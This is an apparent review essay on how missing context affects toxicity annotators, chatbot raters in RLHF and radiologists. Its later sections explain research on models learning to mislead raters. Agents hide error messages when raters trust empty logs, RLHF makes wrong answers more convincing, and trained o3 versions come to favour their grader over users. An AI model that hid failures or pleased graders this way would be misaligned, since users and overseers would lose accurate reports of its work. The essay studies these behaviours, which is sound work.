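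Showing people context doesn't ensure that they read it. In preliminary trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed annotators more of the thread, but the annotators tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers therefore showed only the thread's title and the parent comment, and asked, "Was the parent comment less, more, or equally toxic?" Annotators couldn't answer properly without reading the parent comment. The question may itself have affected the labels, because it prompts annotators to compare two comments when their task is to judge one.

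### A score for context sensitivity

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, used 10,000 random posts from Civil Comments, a public archive of comments on news sites. The archive's original annotators had seen each post alone. Five new annotators per post now saw the parent too. The researchers gave each post p a context-sensitivity score:

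δ(p) = s_oc(p) − s_ic(p)

Here s_oc is the share of annotators who found the post toxic out of context, and s_ic is the share who found it toxic in context. A positive score means the post seemed less toxic when annotators could see the parent post.

In one exchange, a commenter complained that "they" had ruined the environment in their own country and were coming to do the same here. The reply asked whether all Chinese people looked alike to the commenter, and suggested that the commenter was a bigot. Of the annotators who saw only the reply, 70% found it toxic, compared with none of those who also saw the parent comment, so δ = 0.70 − 0 = 0.70. For a milder reply, which called someone a "tattle tale", the share rose from 36.6% without the parent comment to 80% with it, so δ = 0.366 − 0.80 = −0.434.

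Such large changes were rare. The share stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the researchers reduced the shares to a toxic or non-toxic label, 94.7% of labels stayed the same. The other 5.3% changed, almost exactly the same proportion as on Wikipedia.

Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, because the two shares came from different people and often from different numbers of people. Xenos and colleagues report ten original annotators per post, but Yue and Vance rebuilt the archive's reply threads for *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) and found that most comments had four. Suppose context has no effect and every annotator has a 10% chance of calling a certain post toxic. Ten original annotators and five new ones would then produce different shares about 73% of the time, with the share falling in 41% of cases and rising in 32%. With four original annotators,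 falls and rises would be nearly equally common, but the shares would still differ 61% of the time. A drop from 70% to zero is much harder to explain by chance.

Xenos and colleagues called their result consistent with the 2020 study, which they said found that annotators perceived fewer toxic posts when they saw the parent post. The 2020 paper reports the opposite for both its datasets. The workshop version, *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021), contains the same error, even though two of its three authors also worked on the 2020 study.

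Yue and Vance used the same relabelled posts to measure how strongly toxic replies are linked to toxic parent comments. Annotators who saw only the replies labelled replies to toxic comments as toxic 2.48 times as often as replies to harmless ones. With the parent visible, the ratio was 3.36. The parent may have revealed that some replies joined in an attack, or its tone may have affected how annotators judged the reply. In the labels from the language models that Yue and Vance tested, the link was weaker when the parent was included. Even with this context, the models still treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity.

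### Why context lowered the numbers on Twitter

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, used 8,018 tweets, each with at least one earlier tweet in its thread. Three crowd workers labelled each tweet after seeing all the earlier tweets in the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets alone. Workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive in isolation and 10% in context. Much of the difference involved swearing, which friends often use in fun. The correlation between profanity and an abusive label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it.

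Annotators labelled 6% of tweets abusive when they saw more than five earlier tweets, compared with 12% when they saw one. Part of this gap comes from the tweets themselves, because annotators who saw no context also labelled fewer tweets from long threads abusive (14% against 20%). But context also reduced abusive labels more in the longest threads (by 56%) than in the shortest (by 42%). At least some of these annotators must have read the long threads, unlike those in the preliminary Wikipedia trials.

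*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul et al., 2021) examines the same tweets label by label. About one in eight labels (1,070) had changed, 81% of them from toxic to non-toxic. One author then judged why the labels had changed. In 55% of cases the annotators had needed the context, and in 10% it had misled them. Another 21% of the changes were labelling mistakes, and 14% were arbitrary.

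The seemingly contradictory Wikipedia and Twitter results are more alike when one separates the comments that seemed toxic when read alone from those that seemed harmless.

| | Toxic when seen alone | Changed to non-toxic in context | Harmless when seen alone | Changed to toxic in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (250 comments) | 11 | 4 (36%) | 239 | 9 (4%) |
| Twitter (8,018 tweets) | 1,472 | about 870 (59%) | 6,546 | about 200 (3%) |

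On both sites, a large share of the comments that looked toxic alone looked harmless in context, and a small share of those that looked harmless alone looked toxic in context. Whether context raises or lowers the total number of toxic labels therefore also depends on how many comments look toxic alone. If the Twitter rates applied to Wikipedia, 2.6% of all comments would change from toxic to harmless and 3.0% from harmless to toxic, so the total would rise slightly. At those rates, context raises the total when fewer than about 5% of comments look toxic alone and lowers it when more do. Wikipedia was just below that level and Twitter far above it. Yue and Vance put the toxic share of Civil Comments at 7.6%, also above that level, which fits the fall that Xenos and colleagues found there.

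This calculation is rough because the Wikipedia rates are based on 13 changed labels and the sites differ in other ways. Menini and colleagues could also recover only 39% of the abusive tweets in the dataset they started from, compared with 55% of the others. Users or Twitter had removed many of the rest. The abusive-looking tweets that remained may have been milder than usual, which would make annotators more likely to judge them not abusive after seeing the context.

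### Tighter controls and harder comments

*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) controlled best for differences between annotators. Ten trained students labelled 10,759 YouTube comments about COVID-19 both with and without the surrounding conversation, but nobody labelled the same comment twice. In the first round, they read full discussion threads under particular videos. Two weeks later, they judged isolated comments in random order.

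The share of comments that raters labelled "acceptable" was 2.5 percentage points higher without context. Agreement between raters was 3.5 points higher with context, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, discounts chance agreement. This suggests that some comments were ambiguous without context.

The rarest category, "violent", changed most between the two rounds. Among paired judgments of the same comment, 62 pairs changed from "violent" in context to "acceptable" alone, and only 23 did the reverse. A comment can be counted more than once. Both annotators in the isolated round accepted a remark about disinfecting "the room" with a bomb, while both who could see that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent. Most of the starkest disagreements depended on the video or the whole thread rather than nearby replies, so experiments that add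 only the parent comment may underestimate the effect of missing context.

Here too, the literature is unreliable on the direction of the effect. Ljubešić and colleagues cite the Civil Comments study as evidence that context makes annotators find more toxicity, but annotators in that study found less when they had context.

Context matters much more for comments chosen because they are likely to be hateful. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, searched for hate words to collect 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each made up of a parent comment and a reply. Annotators labelled each reply as hate, counter-hate (a challenge to someone else's hate) or neutral. One group saw only the reply, while the other saw the parent first and had to wait a few seconds before seeing the reply. Of the replies that the group with context labelled as hate, 34% were labelled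 neutral by the group without it. For replies labelled as counter-hate, the share was 55%. These percentages follow the headings of the paper's table, but the paper's text describes them the other way round.

The table and the overall frequency of each label together imply that about 38% of labels changed. This is less than the "most" in the abstract, but about seven times the share in the random samples. The categories partly explain the higher share, because an annotator can hardly recognise counter-hate without seeing the hate it counters.

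### Context is not a substitute for knowing the people

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, varied both the context and the annotators. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people, and had a language model write comments to go before and after each post. One set of comments was meant to be harmful and another benign. After they discarded poor ones, 4,302 versions with context remained. They recruited 828 annotators in the United States, and half the judgments of each post came from members of the group it was about.

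Annotators labelled 40% of posts toxic both with and without context, but context changed the labels in both directions. It tended to make posts about Muslims, women and Black people seem more toxic, and posts about the other five groups less so. These changes balanced out partly because the researchers deliberately wrote both harmful and benign contexts. They also showed every post without context first, so the order might have affected the results.

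Group members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. Showing outsiders the conversation reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, which suggests that missing context was not the only cause.

An earlier experiment gave annotators information about the writer's dialect instead of more of the conversation. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked separate groups of crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets. Each group gave five judgments per tweet. A control group saw only the text. A second group also saw a software estimate of the tweet's dialect. A third group was told to consider the writer's likely race, inferred from the dialect.

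In 42.5% of their answers, annotators in the control group said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% when annotators knew the likely dialect and 30.1% when they considered the likely race. Annotators who considered race were also less likely to find the tweets offensive to themselves (18.0% against 26.9%), but the dialect label had no statistically significant effect on answers to that question.

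A speaker of the dialect could have recognised it without the hint, so the hint mainly supplied local knowledge that the annotators lacked. About three quarters of the annotators were White. Sap and colleagues caution that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment had no reference standard to show whether the more lenient answers were more accurate. If they were, the control group flagged many comments wrongly.

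Software can learn such false alarms. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets, then tested it on tweets that the set's annotators had considered inoffensive. The classifier wrongly labelled as offensive 46% of the tweets in African American English and 9% of those in English associated with White users.

A hint about dialect also won't correct an annotator's prejudices. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. They were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review.

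### A small average effect and a large one on flagged comments

Missing context leaves most labels unchanged. In the two random samples, about 5% of yes-or-no labels changed when annotators saw the parent comment. On Twitter, about one in eight changed. If just over half of those changes really depended on context, as Anuchitanukul and colleagues judged, the true figure for Twitter is about 7%.

But most comments are plainly harmless, and a reviewer would label them correctly with or without context. Judged against the labels given in context, the annotators who saw comments alone missed 9 of the 16 toxic comments on Wikipedia and about a quarter of the abusive tweets. Of the comments they labelled toxic, 4 of 11 on Wikipedia and 59% on Twitter were false alarms. Noise inflates these rates, because two groups of annotators would disagree about some comments even if both saw the same context.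 Even if only 55% of the Twitter false alarms were due to missing context, those would still be about a third of all the tweets labelled abusive by annotators who lacked it.

Moderators of reported posts mostly see comments that already look bad, and context is most likely to clear those comments. An average over random comments therefore understates how much context matters in their work.

Showing every parent comment would take extra time, so Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts needed it. They counted a post as context-sensitive if its two toxicity scores differed by more than their combined standard errors, a fairly lenient threshold that posts can pass by chance. Of the 250 posts the model ranked highest, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random posts. A platform could use such a model to decide when to show a moderator the parent comment.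 But the model receives only the post, and a remark like "Great argument!" gives little sign that a reviewer needs to know what came before.

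## Rating chatbot answers without knowing the user or the facts

Chatbot companies pay workers called raters to judge a chatbot's answers, then use those judgments to change the chatbot. The annotators in the toxicity experiments did similar work, but nobody used their labels to change the people or scripted models that had produced the comments. If many raters share a misreading, the chatbot can learn it and repeat it to all its users, whereas a moderator who misreads a post affects that post and its author.

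Raters often lack details about the person who asked the question, such as their age, health or debts. They may also be unable to tell whether an answer is true, or whether a model actually did the task it was given.

### How ratings change a chatbot

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already write passable answers. The developer has the language model write two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. The developer then has the language model write many new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A limited number of human judgments can therefore influence answers that no rater sees.

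The mathematics usually assumes that raters are inconsistent but sensible:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( β × (value of A − value of B) )

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably raters pick the better answer. If β is 1 and A is worth one point more than B, raters choose A 73% of the time. A developer can also work backwards from a 73% preference to a one-point difference. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that if raters see everything that matters, a developer can infer the value of every outcome, up to a constant, from enough comparisons. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so the developer has enough information to train the model well. The rest of the paper is about what happens when raters see less.

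### What raters see and how long they have

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked OpenAI documents to describe a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's guide asks for accurate, helpful answers that fit the user's intent and have a clear and suitably warm style. Raters also help to train ChatGPT not to flatter users or present itself as a person. They can often see those faults in the conversation, but may not be able to spot a factual mistake from it.

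Some tasks include a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which gives an overview of what the person has used ChatGPT for and may mention where they live. The dashboard leaves out the username, and OpenAI runs conversations through a filter that removes personal information. OpenAI says the filter can miss private details and can also remove too much. Removing private details can make advice harder to judge, because whether it is good may depend on the user's age, town or illness.

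Time limits vary widely, probably because the tasks do. In a 2023 Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews, Google's contractors said they had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, on subjects from medication doses to state laws. A contractor who wrote prompts and ideal answers for an unnamed client recalled in The Spinoff that tasks with several turns initially came with up to three hours, including time to find a suitable image, with a timer running throughout.

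Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, who did various kinds of work besides rating chatbots. More than half of those whose tasks had an estimated time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The median wage was $15 an hour. The union has an interest in the findings because it represents workers, and the survey did not measure how accurate the respondents' work was.

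Raters don't always know the subject either. Android Authority reported that Google's contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could once skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024 Google told them to stop skipping such prompts, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Under the new rules, they were to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise.

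Someone who knows no chemistry can still tell whether a chemistry answer is rude, confusing or off topic, so ratings under the new rule have some value. But if raters can't check the content, they may rate a confident false answer as highly as a true one, and the reward model will learn mainly from style.

Many raters are now specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes corporate professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees. They can find errors a layperson would miss, but a doctor rating medical answers still won't know that the user has kidney disease unless it is in the record.

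### Careless raters and missing facts

The scale of the work makes supervision difficult. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Other contractors check their work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast completion. The rules forbid AI even for translation or grammar, and several people have lost their jobs for breaking them. When a rater copies a chatbot's verdict, the rating contains no human judgment.

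Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. They doubted it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

A few raters choosing at random may do little harm. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer the better of two answers. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the share falls to 68%. If that rater instead always picks the worse answer, it falls to 63%. The better answer still wins in both cases, but the reward model learns a smaller difference between the two.

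Adding raters can reduce the influence of one careless rater, but it can't supply a fact that none of them knows.

### The same advice for different users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much facts about the user can change a safety rating. They collected questions about health and money that anyone might ask, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions covered four themes in each domain, such as debt or weight management, with six questions per theme.

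People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, health, family and education. OpenAI's o3, a language model, then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once for each relevant user. The researchers did not validate these scores against human ratings.

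The table averages the scores for the three chatbots.

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health advice | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The drop was similar for all three chatbots in both domains. The judge without a profile also slightly underrated the advice for people with few vulnerabilities.

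The score without a profile could still be right on average. If one user in ten were highly vulnerable and the rest were evenly split between the other two groups, the average score for financial advice with profiles would be 4.9, the same as without them. A company that looked only at the average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

One of the invented users is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She asks how someone could lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. The chatbot recommends eating less than she burns, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but counting and measuring could trigger a relapse in her. The chatbot does suggest that people with a history of disordered eating consult a professional, but only at the end.

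A rater without the profile couldn't know that this user was in danger, but could notice that some people who ask this question will have had an eating disorder, and that the warning comes after the instructions. Raters who consider the whole range of likely users can catch some problems that raters who imagine an average user will miss.

The second published case is less convincing. A single father earns $18,000 a year from irregular work, owes $3,500 on a credit card and has no savings. He asks whether to invest or save a small inheritance. The chatbot suggests putting the money in a savings account while he decides, and then paying off expensive debt. Kempermann and colleagues consider the first step harmful because the card charges more than 20% interest and the account pays about 4%. That is true, but a month's delay in repaying $3,500 costs about $47 at a difference of 16 percentage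 points. Their better argument is that certificates of deposit and retirement accounts may overwhelm a man under financial stress and lead him to put off the decision.

### How much of the two-point drop is real

The judge's instructions may account for part of the result. When it had a user's profile, the judge could score an answer to a highly vulnerable user one point lower than the ordinary scoring rules suggested, and an answer to a user with low vulnerability one point higher. If it always did this, the instructions alone would explain about half of the drop in scores for highly vulnerable users. They could also explain the entire rise for users with low vulnerability, which was never more than three quarters of a point.

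The researchers also asked the professionals to consider how unsafe advice could hurt each client before filling in the profile. The profiles are therefore useful for finding dangers but aren't a representative sample of people who ask for advice. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, and Kempermann and colleagues make a similar distinction.

Repeating the experiment with human raters would be valuable but expensive, because the raters would need to be clinicians and financial advisers, and they would need training before they agreed on what the scores meant.

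### What users would say about themselves

Real users often explain their situation, which could give both the chatbot and the rater the missing facts. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts using two rankings of the 14 factors. Ten professionals per theme ranked the factors by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

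The two rankings were very similar. Their top fives shared an average of 4.5 factors for health and 3.75 for finance, so the choice of ranking made no significant difference to the scores. The professionals sometimes disagreed with one another, however, and their agreement on questions about substance use was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Disclosing five facts raised the score for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4 when the judge had the full profile, but this was still roughly a point below the score from a judge without it. The paper's summary calls the effect of disclosure minimal, but the detailed results are more encouraging for finance, where the average gap between the two scores fell by about half for Claude and by about 60% for the other two chatbots. For health advice, the gap fell by about 35% for Claude and 38% for Gemini.

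The gap can narrow when the question includes more facts about the user, because the chatbot can give safer advice and a judge without the profile can read the same facts. The remaining gap comes from what the question still leaves out and from the judge's instructions.

People may also disclose less than they predict. A teenager who is hiding an eating disorder from her family might not mention it to a chatbot. Memory summaries like those in Project Lily could supply facts from earlier conversations, but they can also be incomplete, and Kempermann and colleagues did not test them.

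### Replacing raters with model judges

A model judge can read a long profile in seconds, which removes the time pressure, but it helps only if it changes its judgment when the facts require it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with 13 language models, including three built to judge safety.

In one test, the models classified 194 English requests as safe or unsafe. The requests contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which the researchers expected to be new to most of the models. People had already labelled each request, and the models were scored against those labels. The models judged each request first without help and then with a short explanation of the unfamiliar term.

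The explanations raised the models' F1 score by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Some smaller models caught up with much stronger ones. Irrelevant explanations did little harm, unlike the distracting material in some experiments with people.

On a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms did not consistently help the models acting as judges, probably because most of them already knew the terms.

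The models were much less flexible when new information conflicted with what they had learned in training. A company might tell its judge that requests about alcohol are unsafe, because of the rules where it operates, or that a certain kind of sexual content is acceptable. Alloula and colleagues found that the models mostly kept applying the safety standards they had learned, despite such instructions. A company therefore can't assume that a judge will apply local rules written into its prompt.

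These findings seem to conflict with those of Kempermann and colleagues, whose judge lowered its scores by two points after reading a profile, but the tasks were different. Kempermann's judge used a seven-point scale and had to discuss each of the user's vulnerabilities before scoring. Lowering a score was also easier than changing a yes-or-no verdict against the model's training, because models already tend to associate illness and poverty with risk.

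Alloula and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by In and colleagues in which common safety judges missed many unsafe answers when they had to assess safety for a particular user. A judge with this weakness could still agree closely with people on ordinary cases, so a developer who wants to replace human raters should test the judge on pairs of cases in which one fact about the user reverses the right verdict.

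### When raters see only part of what the model did

Chatbots increasingly search the web, run programs and edit files, but a rater may see only the final message or a short log. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand sometimes moved between the object and the camera instead, and the raters, who saw a flat image, couldn't tell that it wasn't holding the object.

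Lang and colleagues turned this problem into a mathematical theory. Let s be everything that happened while the model did a task, and let G(s) be its true value, called the return. The rater sees only an observation o, such as the log. From it, the rater forms a belief B(s|o), which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced that log. The rater's estimate of the value is the average of G over those possibilities:

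estimated value of o = sum over s of B(s|o) × G(s)

The rater then compares observations using the same choice formula as before, but with estimated values. But standard training assumes the rater saw everything, so it gives each course of events the value it appeared to have. This inferred return is written G_obs(s).

A policy is a rule for how the model behaves in each situation. The developer wants the policy with the highest average true return, J. Training instead optimizes for the highest average inferred return, J_obs, so an action that looks good but achieves little still raises J_obs.

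### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater's estimate of what the model achieved (G_obs) can be higher or lower than what it actually achieved (G). For each course of events, the overestimation error is G_obs − G if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs, with negative values again set to zero. E+ and E− are the averages of these two errors under a given policy.

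Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: E+ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs. The model looks better while raters overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: E− is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J. The model gives raters a less pessimistic picture of its work, but the work itself is worth less.

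Overjustification corrects a mistaken impression, but it can use up time needed for other work. The paper's example is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning. If the student spends the whole hour proving how much work they did, the adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan.

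The theorem compares a truly optimal policy with one that training would select. If the selected policy is not optimal, and the optimal policy does not get the highest score from raters, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof takes only a few lines. For any policy, the average difference between appearance and reality is

J_obs − J = E+ − E−

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the selected policy, so the right side must be too. This requires a higher E+, a lower E−, or both. A higher E+ combined with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E− combined with the lower J is overjustification.

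Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" for behaviour that systematically creates false beliefs because doing so brings a reward.

### A model that says nothing about its failures

Two versions of a model each succeed at a task 60% of the time. Raters score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The first version reports every result, so raters know what happened and it averages 0.6. The second reports nothing. If raters assume that an unreported result is a success 80% of the time, perhaps because that was true of an earlier model or an easier task, the second version averages 0.8.

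Training would favor the silent version, although it is no better at the task. The silent version already counts as deceptive inflation relative to the version that reports, because raters overestimate it more and score it higher. The theorem doesn't apply yet, because both versions have a true value of 0.6, so the silent one is no worse.

In practice, a hidden failure usually does harm, because the user discovers it later or never. The last column of the table assumes that each hidden failure carries an extra penalty of 0.25 and that raters take this possibility into account.

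| | Reports every result | Silent, no extra cost | Silent, hidden failures cost 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value (J) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Value to raters (J_obs) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Overestimation (E+) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Underestimation (E−) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The theorem now applies. Training still favors the version that stays silent (0.75 to 0.60), even though users would be better off with the version that reports (0.60 to 0.50).

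Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. Suppose silence carries no extra penalty, but the reports are long and reading each one reduces the value to the user by 0.1. The silent version is then truly better, with a value of 0.6 against 0.5 for the reporting version. If raters assume that silence means success only 40% of the time, they rate the silent version 0.4 and the reporting version 0.5. Training then produces a model that shows users too much proof of its work, which is called overjustification.

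The training goes wrong here because raters misjudge what silence means. If they correctly assumed a 60% success rate, their average scores would be right in every version of the example, even though they couldn't tell which silent tasks had failed. But their assumption would have to stay correct as the model changed. Showing them whether each task succeeded would be simpler.

### What the theorem assumes

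The result assumes that the rater has fixed values, averages over possible events and compares answers with the choice formula above. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the best policy according to them. Real training guarantees none of this. Lang and colleagues call the rational-choice assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

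The theory also leaves out an important problem with chatbots, which routinely tell raters that a task succeeded. The AI in the model can't do this, because observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on what the AI does. The theorem also doesn't indicate how large the deception will be. A policy that slightly misleads raters in one case out of a thousand could satisfy the definition.

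Lang and colleagues tested the theory in small simulations with an artificial rater. In one, an agent installs graphics software and can discard the error messages. When the rater was not suspicious enough of an empty log, the agent learned to hide the errors. It switched to honest logging at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In another simulation, an agent could produce a long log to prove that it had installed a package, and it did so when the rater was too suspicious.

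Lang and colleagues then gave the training process information about what the rater could see and believed, so that it could interpret the rater's choices correctly. Standard training had not found the best policy in any of the four cases, while the modified version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because several different sets of values would have explained the rater's choices equally well. More feedback of the same kind cannot resolve that ambiguity.

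The fix also requires a precise description of what raters believe, which no company has. When the choices do determine the true values, a small mistake in that description causes only a small mistake in the result. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, 2025) later relaxed the requirement further. A less exact belief model is enough if it covers the rater's real beliefs, and the paper makes a preliminary proposal for building one from the internal representations of a large AI model.

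Companies could also combine many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones in which raters see everything the model did. Lang and colleagues mention this option, which doesn't require guessing what raters believe.

### Do models learn to satisfy raters?

The theory concerns training that works perfectly, so it needs evidence from real models. In an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The models' tasks were to answer questions about long texts and to solve programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

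Lang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for the kind of deception they describe. The experiment concerns limited time as much as limited information, since a person with more time could have seen some of the errors. The researchers compared models before and after training and kept the time limits short, so the result doesn't show how much extra time would have helped. The models are also old by 2026 standards.

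In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested whether models come to favour the person or program that grades them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

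This is direct evidence that training can strengthen a preference for pleasing the grader, at least in one model without safety training. The experiment did not vary what the grader could see, but the conflict it set up resembles one that missing context can cause, where a rater rewards an answer the user would be better off without.

Training can make a reviewer less effective even if the model never learns to mislead anyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 30 errors were visible and 20 depended on missing context. Raters can recognise and penalise visible errors, so training might remove 27 of those and none of the others, leaving 23 errors. Users would then face fewer than half as many errors as before, but a reviewer who still catches 90% of visible errors would find about 12% of all errors, down from 54%.

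## Doctors who diagnose without seeing the patient in person

Doctors were diagnosing patients from incomplete records long before people were hired to rate chatbot outputs. A radiologist usually reads a scan with a short request form from the doctor who ordered it, and may never meet the patient. The form should include clinical information such as symptoms, medical history and the suspected diagnosis, but often leaves some of it out. Medical research can help test separately whether missing clinical information makes diagnoses worse and whether distance does so even when the doctor has that information.

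Most of these studies are about diagnoses that doctors made themselves, without AI. They are still relevant to reviewing AI, because a record with too little information to support a diagnosis also has too little to check an AI's diagnosis. But they can't measure how much doctors defer to AI, since these doctors had no AI diagnosis to accept or reject.

### Reading the same scans twice

In the usual experiment, radiologists read a set of scans without clinical information, wait weeks or months, and read the same scans again with it. Because the same people read the same scans both times, differences in skill or case difficulty can't explain the result. However, the radiologists may remember some scans, especially if the gap is short, and in one study of stroke patients it was only 30 minutes. If the information always comes second, any improvement from practice also looks like a benefit of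 the information.

*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies published between 1963 and 2019, most of which used this design. Sixteen measured accuracy, and only two of those found no change when radiologists had more information. The median quality score of the studies was 4 out of 9.

Precise facts about the injury were particularly useful. In one experiment, seven readers looked for subtle fractures and dislocations in 50 X-rays of injured limbs. They were right 72% of the time when they had only a general description, such as "injured hand", and 80% when they knew exactly where it hurt. In another, a drawing that marked the painful spot helped radiologists find 73% of subtle foot fractures, up from 67%, without raising more false alarms. It also reduced their time per case from 53 seconds to 50.

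A radiologist can also learn from clinical information which question to answer. In a study of neck scans, radiologists always described the arteries to the brain when asked about them in the request, and never did otherwise. A radiologist who doesn't know the question can write a correct report that omits what the patient's doctor needed.

Doctors may need the patient's history before they look at the image. In a 1994 experiment, nine readers examined children's X-rays with no history, with the history first, or with the history afterwards. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.675 without the history and 0.745 with it first. When the history came afterwards, they scored 0.693, which was not significantly better than with no history. This suggests that the history helped mainly by guiding their search.

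### A gain of ten points or three

Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, gave three radiologists the CT scans of 84 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. At least three months later, the radiologists read the scans again in a different order, this time with the information from the original request form, except for any suspected diagnosis. The researchers scored the readings against pathology reports and follow-up examinations, which are a stronger reference standard than another radiologist's opinion.

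| Reader's experience | Accuracy without information | Accuracy with information |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 85% | 92% |
| 10 years | 77% | 83% |
| 1 year | 70% | 86% |
| All three | 77% | 87% |

The figures are for finding the primary tumour, where the cancer began. Missed tumours fell from 52 to 32 out of 192 readings, and false alarms from five to one out of 60. The least experienced reader, a trainee with a year's experience, accounted for about half of the improvement and was the only one whose individual gain was statistically significant. But the trainee may have learned a good deal from three more months of ordinary work. The study can't separate that learning from the effect of the information, because the reading without information always came first.

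The benefit also varied by disease. Accuracy in finding lung cancer rose from 63% to 89%, while accuracy for liver cancer fell from 74% to 70%, a difference that could easily be chance. For tumours that had spread to the lymph nodes, overall accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, which could also be chance, but agreement between the three readers fell (from a kappa of 0.42 to 0.29). An organisation that measured quality by agreement would have concluded that the extra information made its reviewers worse.

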